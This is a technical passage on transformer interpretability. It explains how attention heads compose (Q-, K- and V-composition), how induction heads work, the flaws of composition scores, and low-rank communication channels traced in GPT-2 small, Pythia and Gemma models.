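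Janiak and colleagues also wrote prompts on which direct logit attribution gives a false explanation. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than for "top", and the method attributes a significant part of this difference to head L0H2. The attribution stayed the same across 300 replacements of the head's input with unrelated text. A head that supports "bottom" regardless of the text can't have inferred it from the prompt. Three other prompts, which lead to "State", "Church" and a double underscore in Python code, gave the same result. For four other heads with high attribution, replacing the input changed the attribution strongly, as it should. They picked the four tokens because their unembedding directions align with L0H2's output, so these examples don't show how often the problem arises.

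One recommended safeguard is to average over prompts with different correct answers, so that constant contributions cancel out. Another is activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output from another run and then recomputes the later layers.

Contributions often cancel each other, whether or not deletion is the cause. Across 18 models, Oskin found that the contributions against the predicted token add up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. If one ranks components by the absolute size of their contributions, between 3,000 and 200,000 appear to matter for a single prediction, but the same attribution gives only dozens of components when measured against the net contribution.

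## How one attention head feeds another

The heads in GELU-4L that deleted L0H2's output read it through their value matrices. A head's output can also enter a later head's queries or keys, where it changes which positions the later head attends to. Elhage and colleagues call these three cases Q-, K- and V-composition. The virtual weights from head 1 to a later head 2 are $W_Q^2W_O^1$, $W_K^2W_O^1$ or $W_V^2W_O^1$, where the superscripts number the heads. In GPT-2 small, each of these matrices is only 64 by 64.

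### Where a head attends and what it moves

Take a model with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLP layers. Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$. Head 1 adds the vector $m_i = \sum_k A^1_{ik}W^1_{OV}e_k$, so head 2 reads the stream $e_i + m_i$. Its score between positions $i$ and $j$ then has four parts:

$$(e_i+m_i)^\top W^2_{QK}(e_j+m_j) = e_i^\top W^2_{QK}e_j + m_i^\top W^2_{QK}e_j + e_i^\top W^2_{QK}m_j + m_i^\top W^2_{QK}m_j .$$

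The term $e_i^\top W^2_{QK}e_j$ depends only on the tokens at the two positions, as in a one-layer model. The term $m_i^\top W^2_{QK}e_j$ is Q-composition, in which information that head 1 brought to position $i$ affects where head 2 attends from $i$. The term $e_i^\top W^2_{QK}m_j$ is K-composition, in which information that head 1 brought to position $j$ lets head 2 find $j$ by the tokens around $j$ as well as the token at $j$. The last term, $m_i^\top W^2_{QK}m_j$, combines both.

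What head 2 writes at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A^2_{ij}W^2_{OV}e_j + \sum_j A^2_{ij}W^2_{OV}m_j .$$

The second sum is V-composition. It changes what head 2 moves but not the attention weights $A^2_{ij}$. With fixed attention patterns, the sum is linear in the embeddings, so multiplying the two heads' matrices merges them into a single head. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a single head this way because they act inside the softmax.

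### The induction head on a repeated sequence

Suppose the text so far is "a b c a b". The obvious guess for the next token is "c", because "c" followed "b" earlier. Elhage and colleagues found heads that make this prediction and named them induction heads. Such a head has to attend from the second "b" to "c", but nothing in the embedding of "c" indicates that it came after "b". A head that only matched equal tokens would attend to the first "b" and copy "b" instead of "c". K-composition solves this by putting the identity of each token into the stream one position later.

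A stream with nine dimensions is enough for an example. The embedding uses the first three for the token, with "a" as $(1,0,0)$, "b" as $(0,1,0)$ and "c" as $(0,0,1)$. The other six start at zero.

The previous-token head, in the first layer, attends from every position to the one before it. Its OV matrix copies dimensions 1 to 3 of that position into dimensions 4 to 6 of the current one. (The first position can attend only to itself, so it gets a second copy of its own token.)

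The induction head, in the second layer, takes its keys only from dimensions 4 to 6, so its key at "c" is $(0,1,0)$, the code for "b". Its queries are dimensions 1 to 3 multiplied by 5, so the query at the final "b" is $(0,5,0)$. The scores below omit the division by the square root of the head's width.

| Position | Token | Dimensions 4 to 6 | Score from the final "b" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
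| 1 | a | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | b | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | c | (0, 1, 0) | 5 | 0.974 |
| 4 | a | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | b | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.007 |

Finally, the induction head's OV matrix copies dimensions 1 to 3 of the attended positions into dimensions 7 to 9, where the unembedding reads them. The result at the final "b" is $(0.013, 0.013, 0.974)$, so the model predicts "c". If the head wrote into dimensions 1 to 3 instead, its output would mix with the "b" already there.

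The factor of 5 determines how sharply the head selects. With a factor of 1, the weight on "c" would be only 0.40, and the head would mix in the other tokens. This mixing is not necessarily a defect. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit with soft attention can match contexts approximately, and that it then resembles the smoothing methods that older language models used to give some probability to word sequences absent from their training data.

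If the current token has not occurred before, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the first token of the text and do essentially nothing. In the hardest test, the researchers gave the heads a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions, although learned knowledge about which words go together could not have helped them. The copying heads of a one-layer model depend on such knowledge.

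"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also checks this explanation against the weights. If it is right, the K-composition term between tokens, $W_E^\top W^2_{QK}W^1_{OV}W_E$, should match each token with itself, and the OV circuit should raise the logit of the token it receives. Both matrices should then have mostly positive eigenvalues, and for every induction head they did, to an extreme degree. The eigenvalues are separate evidence from the large K-composition that first drew attention to these heads, because a large matrix could just as well have negative eigenvalues.

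An induction head's attention pattern shows that the final "b" attends to "c", but not that it does so because of the "b" before "c". Gradients can also fail to reveal this. When the head attends to "c" with near certainty, its softmax is saturated, so a small change to the key has almost no effect.

Q-composition is a possible alternative to K-composition. If the stream contains position vectors, an early head could attend from the second "b" to the first and copy the first one's position back to the second. A later head could then use that position in its query to attend to the position after the first "b". The models of Elhage and colleagues could not do this because they add position vectors only to the inputs of queries and keys, not to the stream.

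In larger models, removing the previous-token heads also stops induction. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine of them from each of three models and measured how often the top prediction was right on artificial repeated sequences. All three models did poorly on this task even before the removal. Accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1% to zero in OLMo 1B, while removing comparable random heads did no harm. The evidence is weaker for OLMoE, where accuracy fell from 4.8% to 0.3%, but removing random heads also lowered it to 1.3%.

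### The composition score

To find out which heads feed which, Elhage and colleagues computed a composition score for every pair. For K-composition it is

$$\frac{\|W^2_{QK}\,W^1_{OV}\|_F}{\|W^2_{QK}\|_F\;\|W^1_{OV}\|_F}.$$

The score for Q-composition uses the transpose of $W^2_{QK}$ because the query multiplies that matrix from the left. The score for V-composition uses $W^2_{OV}$ instead. Each score lies between 0 and 1 because the norm of a product can't exceed the product of the norms.

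*Thoughts on Formalizing Composition*, a blog post, works out what the score responds to. Write $B$ for the later matrix and $A$ for the earlier one, with singular values $\sigma^B_i$ and $\sigma^A_j$. Then

$$\|BA\|_F^2=\sum_{i,j}\left(\sigma^B_i\,\sigma^A_j\cos\theta_{ij}\right)^2,$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the $i$-th direction that $B$ reads and the $j$-th direction that $A$ writes. The score is high if the directions that $A$ writes most strongly are also the ones that $B$ reads most strongly.

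The formula also shows that the score can be far below 1 even when two heads use the same subspace. For matrices with random directions, the average of $\cos^2\theta_{ij}$ is $1/d$, so in a stream of 768 dimensions the score is about 0.036. If two heads of width 64 use exactly the same subspace, with equal strength in every direction, only 64 of the 4,096 pairs of directions contribute, and the score is $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125. A score of 1 is possible only if each matrix has a single direction and the two coincide.

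Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a smaller denominator, the square root of $\sum_k(\sigma^A_k\sigma^B_k)^2$, where each matrix's singular values are sorted by size. Two heads that fully share a subspace then score 1. Elhage and colleagues kept the simpler denominator and subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape. Like single virtual weights, both versions leave out how active the earlier head is on real text. Later work, such as Wang's map of GPT-2 small and other models, applies such scores to whole models.

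### The two-layer experiment and its bug

The 2021 experiment used a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. The published diagram showed only one prominent kind of composition, K-composition between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads were induction heads. Most other heads did not seem to take part in composition, so Elhage and colleagues treated them as a larger collection of skip-trigram tables.

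The diagram was wrong because of a bug in their own software, a library that speeds up calculations with low-rank matrices by replacing a product $AB$ with the smaller $BA$. This is legitimate for the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the non-zero eigenvalues, which are the same for both. The library applied the same rule to the Frobenius norm, for which it fails. For example,

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\quad B=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\quad BA=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

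Both products have a trace of zero, but the norm of $AB$ is 1 and that of $BA$ is 0.

For K-composition, the intended quantity was $\|W_Q^{2\top}W_K^2W_O^1W_V^1\|_F$. Depending on the case, the library computed either

$$\|W_K^2\,W_O^1\,W_V^1\,W_Q^{2\top}\|_F\quad\text{or}\quad\|W_V^1\,W_Q^{2\top}\,W_K^2\,W_O^1\|_F .$$

Both contain the factor $W_K^2W_O^1$, which measures whether the later head's keys read what the earlier head writes. But they also contain $W_V^1W_Q^{2\top}$, which measures whether the earlier head reads from the same directions as the later head's queries. Both conditions hold in the nine-dimensional example. The induction head's queries read dimensions 1 to 3 and its keys read dimensions 4 to 6, and the previous-token head copies from the first set into the second. The mistaken formula therefore detected induction circuits well but missed most other composition.

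The corrected figure still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head. It also shows more composition elsewhere, mainly because two of the induction heads depend on a second early head, which attends to the last several tokens. This presumably lets those two induction heads match more than one preceding token. Elhage and colleagues had already seen such circuits in other two-layer models. They concluded that this model contained more composition than they had thought, which weakens the original account of many isolated heads and one simple circuit.

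### Virtual attention heads

V-composition turns two heads into what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is $A^2A^1$ and its OV matrix is $W^2_{OV}W^1_{OV}$. If both heads attend to the previous token with weight 0.9, the virtual head attends two tokens back with weight 0.81. If one head attends to the previous clause and another attends to the subject of a clause, the virtual head can attend to the subject of the previous clause.

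Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter more in large models, for two reasons. First, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Second, ordinary heads are larger than some jobs require. For example, whether a text is in the past or present tense is very little information, far less than a head with its own attention pattern and 64 dimensions can move. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, perhaps because virtual heads already do this. But virtual heads have no parameters of their own, so training can't adjust them individually, just as it can't adjust individual virtual weights.

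In the two-layer model, V-composition scores were low, but many weak virtual heads could still matter together. The repeated runs with frozen attention patterns, which measure the effect of longer paths, also test this, because the paths through two heads are the virtual heads. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ stand for all heads of the first and second layers, $e$ for the embeddings and $U$ for the unembedding. Once the patterns are on record, the algebra of the three further runs is:

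1. With no head's output added to the stream, the logits are $Ue$. The saved outputs are $H_1e$ and $H_2e$.
2. With these outputs added, the logits are $U(e+H_1e+H_2e)$. The second layer now reads $e+H_1e$, so its new output is $H_2e+H_2H_1e$.
3. With the outputs from step 2 added, the logits are $U(e+H_1e+H_2e+H_2H_1e)$, the same as in the original model.

The logits of steps 2 and 3 differ only by $UH_2H_1e$, the contribution of all virtual heads, and the loss barely changed between these steps. Most of the benefit came from single heads, mostly those in the second layer. This test doesn't use the faulty norm, so the bug doesn't affect it.

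*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) also freezes attention patterns, so that removing heads doesn't change where later heads attend. The paper calls this "pattern-preserving ablation" and reports similar results when heads are removed without freezing the patterns.

V-composition can matter even in a tiny model. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with two layers, one head per layer and an eight-dimensional residual stream. The model reads three names, such as "John Mary Mary", and has to return the one that occurs only once. Adhikari subtracted the first head's output from the input to the second head's queries, values or keys, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100 percentage points for the queries, 93 for the values and 27 for the keys.

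These numbers are hard to interpret as degrees of importance. Guessing between the two names would be right half the time, so the model did worse than chance without Q- or V-composition. The task also doesn't require composition, since a one-layer model with two heads solved it perfectly.

### A stream with four active subspaces

In a small enough model, one can write down everything the stream carries. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLP layers or normalisation. Each input contains eight item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and the model has to return that item's label. The vocabulary has 32 tokens and there are 32 possible positions.

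Let $t$ be any token embedding and $p$ any position embedding. Everything that the model can write lies in four subspaces:

| What the subspace contains | Vectors that span it | Role after training |
|---|---|---|
| The embeddings | $t$ and $p$ | The first head matches positions, and the second head's query reads the token |
| What head 1 copies | $W^1_{OV}t$ and $W^1_{OV}p$ | The second head's keys read the preceding token |
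| What head 2 copies from the embeddings | $W^2_{OV}t$ and $W^2_{OV}p$ | The output layer reads the label |
| What head 2 copies from head 1's output | $W^2_{OV}W^1_{OV}t$ and $W^2_{OV}W^1_{OV}p$ | Hardly any |

The vectors in the last row are the output of the virtual attention head, which this task doesn't need. Each subspace has at most 64 dimensions, one for each token and position, so together they use at most 256 of the stream's 2,048. Because every direction corresponds to a known token or position, Muşat and colleagues could display the weights as a few tables that give the attention scores and outputs for any input. The largest entries in each table lie either on the diagonal or on the line just below it. The first layer attends to the previous position, the second matches the current item with the item copied to each label, and the output layer returns the label that the second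 head retrieved.

They then analysed training in a simplified version that appends each layer's output to the stream as new coordinates instead of adding it. They proved that if all weights start at zero and the data's distribution is the same after any rotation, the weights stay in a 19-dimensional space, however wide the model is. The proof uses the fact that rotating the data can't change the average gradient, so each block of the weight matrices must be a multiple of a fixed simple matrix.

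Three of the 19 numbers belong to the first layer, 12 to the second and four to the output. The 12 are divided evenly among the four parts of the attention score: direct matches between embeddings, Q-composition, K-composition, and both compositions at once. Only three of the 19 end up large, one per layer and one for the output, and they form exactly an induction head. Training with just these three was slightly faster than training with all 19.

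The model always learns the three parts in the reverse of the order it uses them. It learns the output weight first, because even untrained attention returns an average of the context, which includes the right label. The second head then learns to match items, using the weak trace of each item that the untrained first head passes to its label. The previous-token head is learned last. For $N$ pairs, the process takes time proportional to $N^2$. This part of the proof also assumes that the inputs are orthogonal and that the answer is always the last label.

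Both heads in the experiment were as wide as the residual stream, so the second head could keep its two kinds of output separate. Heads in real models have much less room. In GPT-2 small, a head can write to only 64 dimensions, which both kinds of output would have to share.

### An induction circuit written by hand

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of ordinary proportions on 100 million words of English, located its induction circuit and then tried to build the same circuit without training. The model has 127 million parameters, 12 layers of 12 heads each, a 768-dimensional residual stream and rotary embeddings.

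The trained circuit begins in the first layer, where three heads attend mostly to their own position and write a copy of the current token. The first MLP layer's output varies from token to token but includes a vector that is the same at every position. The two previous-token heads build their queries and keys almost entirely from this vector, so their attention scores depend almost entirely on distance. Rotary embeddings make this possible by rotating pairs of coordinates in each query and key as the position changes, some quickly and some slowly. The fast pairs single out the position one step back, and without them one head's attention to the previous token fell from 0.99 to 0.08. The four induction heads rely mainly on the slow pairs, which hardly depend on distance, so these heads can match tokens that are far apart.

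One induction head receives 88% of its key through the two previous-token heads. Removing both reduced the induction head's attention to the correct token from 0.70 to 0.01 on repeated random sequences. Its query also depends on earlier components, including the first MLP layer and one of the copying heads, so the head uses Q-composition as well as K-composition.

Fittschen and colleagues then wrote these parts into a model with random weights. They reserved separate 64-dimensional subspaces for the current token, the previous token and the induction heads' output, much like the three blocks of the nine-dimensional example. Before training, the induction heads put 74% to 81% of their attention on the correct position.

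The hand-built circuit also helped a model learn. After training on 30 million words, a model with the circuit reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 70.5, compared with 88.4 for a model that started from random weights. A model that started from trained weights with new embeddings and a new tokenizer reached 70.9. The circuit therefore accounts for the entire head start that the trained weights give, although it contains no knowledge of English. The advantage is temporary, because an ordinary model forms its own induction heads after 15 to 30 million words.

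## Narrow channels found in trained language models

A head in GPT-2 small can write to 64 dimensions, but some messages need far fewer. For example, a single direction could carry whether a name has already occurred, because that is a yes-or-no fact. Two research groups have looked for such narrow channels in trained models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, started from the weights of heads known to interact. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, started from what a head attends to on a given prompt and worked back to the components responsible.

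### The indirect-object circuit

Both groups used the task behind Chen and colleagues' test with Alice and Bob, which is called indirect object identification. After "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", the next word should be "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and others worked out how GPT-2 small does it. Leaving out several supporting heads, there are three steps:

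1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat.
2. At "to", inhibition heads attend to the second "John", read this signal through their value matrices, and write a signal of their own.
3. Mover heads, also at "to", read the inhibition signal in their queries. A mover head copies whichever name it attends to into the prediction. The signal lowers its attention to "John", so it copies "Mary".

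The circuit therefore contains V-composition (from duplicate-token heads to inhibition heads) and Q-composition (from inhibition heads to mover heads). Merullo and colleagues examined the duplicate-token head 3.0, the inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and the mover head 9.9. In each label, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

### Splitting a head into 64 parts

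Merullo and colleagues tested whether composition scores identify the pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

They then applied the singular value decomposition, which writes a head's OV matrix in GPT-2 small as a sum of 64 matrices of rank one:

$$W_{OV}=\sum_{m=0}^{63}\sigma_m\,u_m v_m^\top .$$

Part $m$ reads the stream along the direction $v_m$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_m$, and writes along $u_m$. The numbering starts at 0 with the strongest part, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest part of head 8.6. Merullo and colleagues computed a separate composition score for each part.

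For a single part, the score simplifies. If $B$ is the matrix of the later head, transposed for Q-composition, then

$$\frac{\|B\,\sigma_m u_m v_m^\top\|_F}{\|B\|_F\;\sigma_m}=\frac{\|Bu_m\|}{\|B\|_F}.$$

The part's score depends on the direction it writes, not on its strength. The squared score of the whole head is the average of its parts' squared scores, weighted by $\sigma_m^2$. This averaging can hide a narrow channel. Suppose all 64 parts are equally strong, 63 of them score 0.036, as random directions would, and one scores five times as high. The whole head then scores 0.042, which is hard to tell from 0.036.

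In the trained model, part 8.6.2 composes with the mover head far more than the other parts of head 8.6, at five standard deviations above the average. Each of the other inhibition heads also has one dominant part. For V-composition, two parts of the duplicate-token head, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, also stand out. On long sequences of random tokens, these two directions separate repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

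Merullo and colleagues found no such channel for K-composition. When they examined the link from the previous-token head 4.11 to the induction head 5.5, no part of it stood out. The difference makes sense because a flag is enough to mark a repeated name, while an induction head has to match any of 50,257 tokens with its earlier occurrence. One or two directions can hardly distinguish that many tokens.

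Comparing whole subspaces gives the opposite pattern. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by their sum of squared cosines, which counts all 64 dimensions equally, so a perfect match in two dimensions would add only 2 to a sum that can reach 64. Links from previous-token heads, including 4.11, to the keys of induction heads are among the strongest, but the link from duplicate-token heads to the values of inhibition heads is not.

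They also tested how well each measure picks out 36 heads with known roles, most of them from the indirect-object circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scores about 0.25, their measure averaged 0.395 and the ordinary composition score averaged 0.265. This supports the claim that whole-matrix scores are mostly noise in GPT-2 small, though the main comparison did not include scores for rank-one parts.

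### Removing a part from the weights

To test whether the model relies on these parts, Merullo and colleagues set individual singular values to zero and ran the edited model on indirect-object prompts. They measured an "inhibition score", the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. The score is 1 if the head attends only to "Mary" and −1 if it attends only to the first "John".

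Removing the part with the highest composition score from one inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, though removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. These drops are modest, but each edit left the other three inhibition heads intact.

A harsher test removed all but one of the 64 parts in every inhibition head. When the test kept the part that composes most with the mover head, the inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3, so about one direction per head preserved over 40% of the effect. When it kept the part with the largest singular value instead, the score fell to 0.04. The strongest direction in a head's weights is therefore not necessarily the one that matters for a given task.

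### A pointer to the first or second name

A rank-one part always writes along the same direction, so its message is a single number that researchers can set by hand. Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a multiple of such a direction, using 100 prompts in which the repeated name comes first and 100 in which it comes second.

With part 8.10.1, multiples on one side of zero made the mover head avoid the first name, and multiples on the other side made it avoid the second, whether or not the choice was correct. Other parts and random heads did not have this effect. The number therefore encodes a position in the list of names, not the name itself. The inserted vector contained nothing from the prompt, so the mover head must use information in its keys to find the name at that position.

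The duplicate-token channel could also be controlled by adding a vector from its two-dimensional subspace to the residual stream at one of the names, just before the inhibition heads. This changed which name the mover head avoided.

Merullo and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Pythia-160M, with one inhibition head, 6.6, that affects a mover head mainly through one part. In ordinary web text, GPT-2's inhibition heads are active in lists. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", for instance, they attend to the items already named, which the next word should not repeat.

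### Interventions that work by an unintended route

Makelov, Lange and colleagues had warned that changing a subspace can alter a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. For example, suppose a two-dimensional residual stream is $(-1,0)$ on prompt A and $(1,0)$ on prompt B. No later component reads the first coordinate, and one component reads the second, which is zero on all normal text. A researcher picks the diagonal direction $(1,1)$ and moves A's stream along it until its projection onto the diagonal matches B's, which gives $(0,1)$. The component that reads the second coordinate then receives 1 instead of 0, and the output changes. The diagonal therefore looks like a channel that distinguishes A from B, although the model never uses it as one.

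Merullo and colleagues responded by swapping the signal in their inhibition channel between pairs of nearly identical prompts. On average, this removed 97.5% of the difference between the two names' logits, and in 35% of cases the model switched to the other name. They compared these results with those of Makelov and colleagues, who reported −8% and 0% for a baseline, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a single vector derived from gradients for this task.

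A large effect doesn't rule out an unintended route, since a normally dormant route may also have a large effect. The origin of the directions is better evidence. In the example above, the writer writes only along $(1,0)$, which no component reads, so its singular vectors would never suggest the diagonal. An inhibition head, by contrast, writes along its singular directions, and removing one from the weights impairs the unmodified task. It is still uncertain whether the model behaves normally when researchers set a signal to values much larger than it takes on real text.

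### Recalling the missing item of a list

If the inhibition signal is a pointer, it should also matter when there are more than two candidates. Merullo and colleagues tested this with shopping lists. Each prompt names $N$ objects to buy, then repeats all but one of them in shuffled order, and the model must supply the missing one. They wrote 250 prompts for each $N$ from 3 to 20, using 22 everyday objects such as "pencil" and "banana". GPT-2 small tends to answer with the last object, whether or not it is the missing one, and its accuracy falls as the list grows.

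Changing a single inhibition part shifted the mover head's attention to the first or last object, but not reliably to those in between. The researchers therefore varied three parts at once, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They tried 21 values for each, or 9,261 combinations, and recorded which object the mover head attended to most.

The resulting three-dimensional space divides into regions by position in the list. One region corresponds to the first object and another to the last, and each additional object adds a wedge-shaped region between them. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges become small and start to break up.

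Merullo and colleagues then set the three parts to values from the region for the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on lists of three, and to about 51% on lists of eight, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The rest of the model retrieves the object more often when given a good pointer, so part of the difficulty lies in setting the pointer. That isn't the only difficulty, because the model still fails on about half the lists of eight even with a good pointer. The researchers had to know the answer's position to choose the region, so this method can't be used to make the model better at the task.

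The paper's explanation for the trouble with long lists is that this small space becomes crowded. The crowding and the trouble begin at similar list lengths, but the experiment doesn't test whether a larger space would help. Larger models also get worse as lists grow, though more slowly, and Pythia-6.9B does well up to about ten objects. It is unknown whether these models use the same mechanism.

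### Working back from one attention weight

Franco and Crovella came to the singular value decomposition independently, and applied it to QK matrices. If $W_{QK}=\sum_m\sigma_m u_mv_m^\top$, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$S_{ij}=\sum_m (x_i\cdot u_m)\,\sigma_m\,(v_m\cdot x_j).$$

Each term multiplies the query side's component along $u_m$ by the key side's component along $v_m$. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, computed these terms for GPT-2 small on 256 indirect-object prompts. They discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less, treating it as noise. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three. The remaining terms varied by prompt, so a fixed list of channels for each head would miss some.

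The 2025 paper turns this into a search problem. Given that a head attends from $i$ to $j$, the task is to find the fewest earlier components and the fewest directions whose removal would have prevented it. Softmax makes the problem hard because the attention weight depends on the scores of all positions at once. On their poster, Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, replace it with a linear quantity called relative attention, the score of $j$ minus the average score of the other $i-1$ permitted positions:

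$$R_{ij}=S_{ij}-\frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{k\ne j}S_{ik}=x_i^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j-\bar x).$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average stream vector at those other positions, and biases are left out. If the relative attention $R_{ij}$ is zero or less, the score of $j$ is no higher than the average score. Because the exponential function is convex, reducing relative attention to zero therefore guarantees that $j$ gets no more than an average share of the head's attention, $1/i$.

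The search first splits $R_{ij}$ by singular direction. Suppose five directions contribute 3, 2, 0.5, −1 and −0.5, for a total of 4. The first two are enough, because removing them leaves −1. The search then splits $x_i$ into the outputs of earlier components and picks the fewest whose contributions along the chosen directions add up to at least 4. The same procedure works for the attended position. The search starts from the heads that directly affect the answer and repeats these steps for every head it finds, which gives a circuit for one prompt from a single run of the model.

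Franco and Crovella tested the method on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Google's open model Gemma-2 2B. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, choosing a later year in "greater-than" prompts, and choosing a gendered pronoun. The subspaces were consistently small, and the circuits matched published ones about as well as those found by patching activations. Changing the signals affected task performance but barely changed the stream's direction.

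The method also helps explain why idle heads attend to the first token. Franco and Crovella traced this behavior to low-dimensional control signals in the residual stream. These signals are at the attended token in GPT-2 small and at the attending position in Gemma-2 2B.

### Correcting for softmax

The guarantee works in only one direction, because a position can have positive relative attention and still receive little weight. With three positions whose scores are 1, 3 and −5, the relative attention of the first is $1-(-1)=2$, but its softmax weight is only 0.12. A search that continues until relative attention reaches zero can therefore keep removing components long after the head has stopped attending to the position.

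Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, corrected this with a successor, ACC++. It treats each pair of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate signal, whereas the 2025 method chose components and directions independently. It ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the true attention weight, then removes them in that order, recomputing the softmax after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. On the indirect-object task, the circuits shrank as follows.

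| Model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, ACC++ | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

In Gemma-2 2B, 97% of the connections disappeared, so most connections in the earlier circuits were unnecessary for the attention they were supposed to explain. Part of the reduction may come from a more lenient stopping rule. On this task, ACC++ stops when the attention weight falls below $2.5/i$, while zero relative attention implies a weight of at most $1/i$. The researchers chose the threshold by inspecting the distribution of attention weights, and higher thresholds give smaller circuits.

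Most of the remaining signals use a single singular direction. Removing them changed performance on the task more than removing random signals did, although the cosine similarity between the stream before and after removal was close to 0.99. The researchers also had a language model describe each signal from text examples that activate it, then tested whether the description fitted those examples better than random ones. The description passed for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test is easy to pass, since even a vague description can do so.

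### What weights and prompts can each establish

A composition score for a rank-one part, like any virtual weight, is the same for every text and doesn't measure how much the model uses the connection. Attention-causal communication shows that particular signals were necessary for one attention weight on one prompt, with the head's other inputs held fixed. It doesn't show that this attention affected the answer, which Franco and colleagues tested separately. It can trace an important signal to the MLP layer that wrote it, but not to what caused the layer to write it.

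Franco and colleagues found that the signals mover head 9.9 receives at the last token differ sharply with the order of the names, with a negative cosine between the two cases. This is consistent with the pointer described by Merullo and colleagues, which takes opposite signs for the first and second name. The prompt-specific circuits also differ in their earlier steps. Four heads mark the correct name with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair" when it comes second, while the circuit relies on more general cues about parallel structure when it comes first. In Pythia-160M, the circuits vary more with the wording of the prompt than with the order of the names.

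Rotary embeddings make the QK matrix depend on the distance between two tokens, so Merullo and colleagues could not use the weights-only method to compute Q- or K-composition scores for models with these embeddings. Franco and colleagues recover one fixed matrix per head by moving the rotation into the stream vectors. This makes the decomposition practical, but the direction in the original stream that corresponds to a given channel still changes with position.

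### Beyond familiar circuits and small models

Merullo and colleagues knew which heads to examine because others had already mapped the circuit. To test the method without that knowledge, they searched all heads before layer 9 for parts that compose strongly with the mover head's QK matrix. A part of head 8.3, which was not in the known circuit, scored highest. This head attends to words that could plausibly continue the text. In prompts like "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave the noun about 35% of its attention when the noun suited the verb and about 5% when it didn't. Adding a large multiple of the part's direction to the stream raised the mover head's attention to the same words only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect was inconsistent. The search therefore found a plausible connection, but its function is unclear.

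Another objection is that a singular vector may not match one meaningful signal, because the singular vectors of a matrix are always at right angles to each other, while features in superposition generally are not. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives theoretical arguments and experiments for why they tend to match, provided that the model represents features as directions. The weaker results of automatic description in Gemma-2 2B suggest that the match is far from perfect.

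Some later work covers more models. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) reduces the QK matrix of each of five "decision heads" across four models to one pair of directions. It then scores earlier heads by how strongly they write along the key direction, after accounting for how the layers in between change their output.

*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) measures whole heads in five models, the largest being Mistral-7B. In the three models with heads of width 128, the QK matrices need 66 to 75 singular directions to reach a set share of their variance. The same heads' attention scores on real text need only 10 or 11 for the same share. These figures are medians over all heads, from five texts. The weights therefore have room for many channels, but any one text uses only a small part of that room. Ten dimensions is more than the inhibition signal's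 one or two, but those ten cover everything that determines where a head attends across a text, which may include several such signals.

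## Maps of a whole model, and directions that many components read

Wang scored every writer against every later reader without choosing a task, whereas Merullo and colleagues, and Franco and Crovella, started from a particular head or prompt. The writers and readers are attention heads, single neurons, and the matrices that connect the stream to tokens and positions. The study covers seven models: GPT-2 small, medium and large, three Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo-125M, an open model similar to GPT-2 small.

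Each pair gets a composition score. For two neurons, the score is the absolute cosine similarity between the earlier neuron's write direction and the later neuron's read direction.

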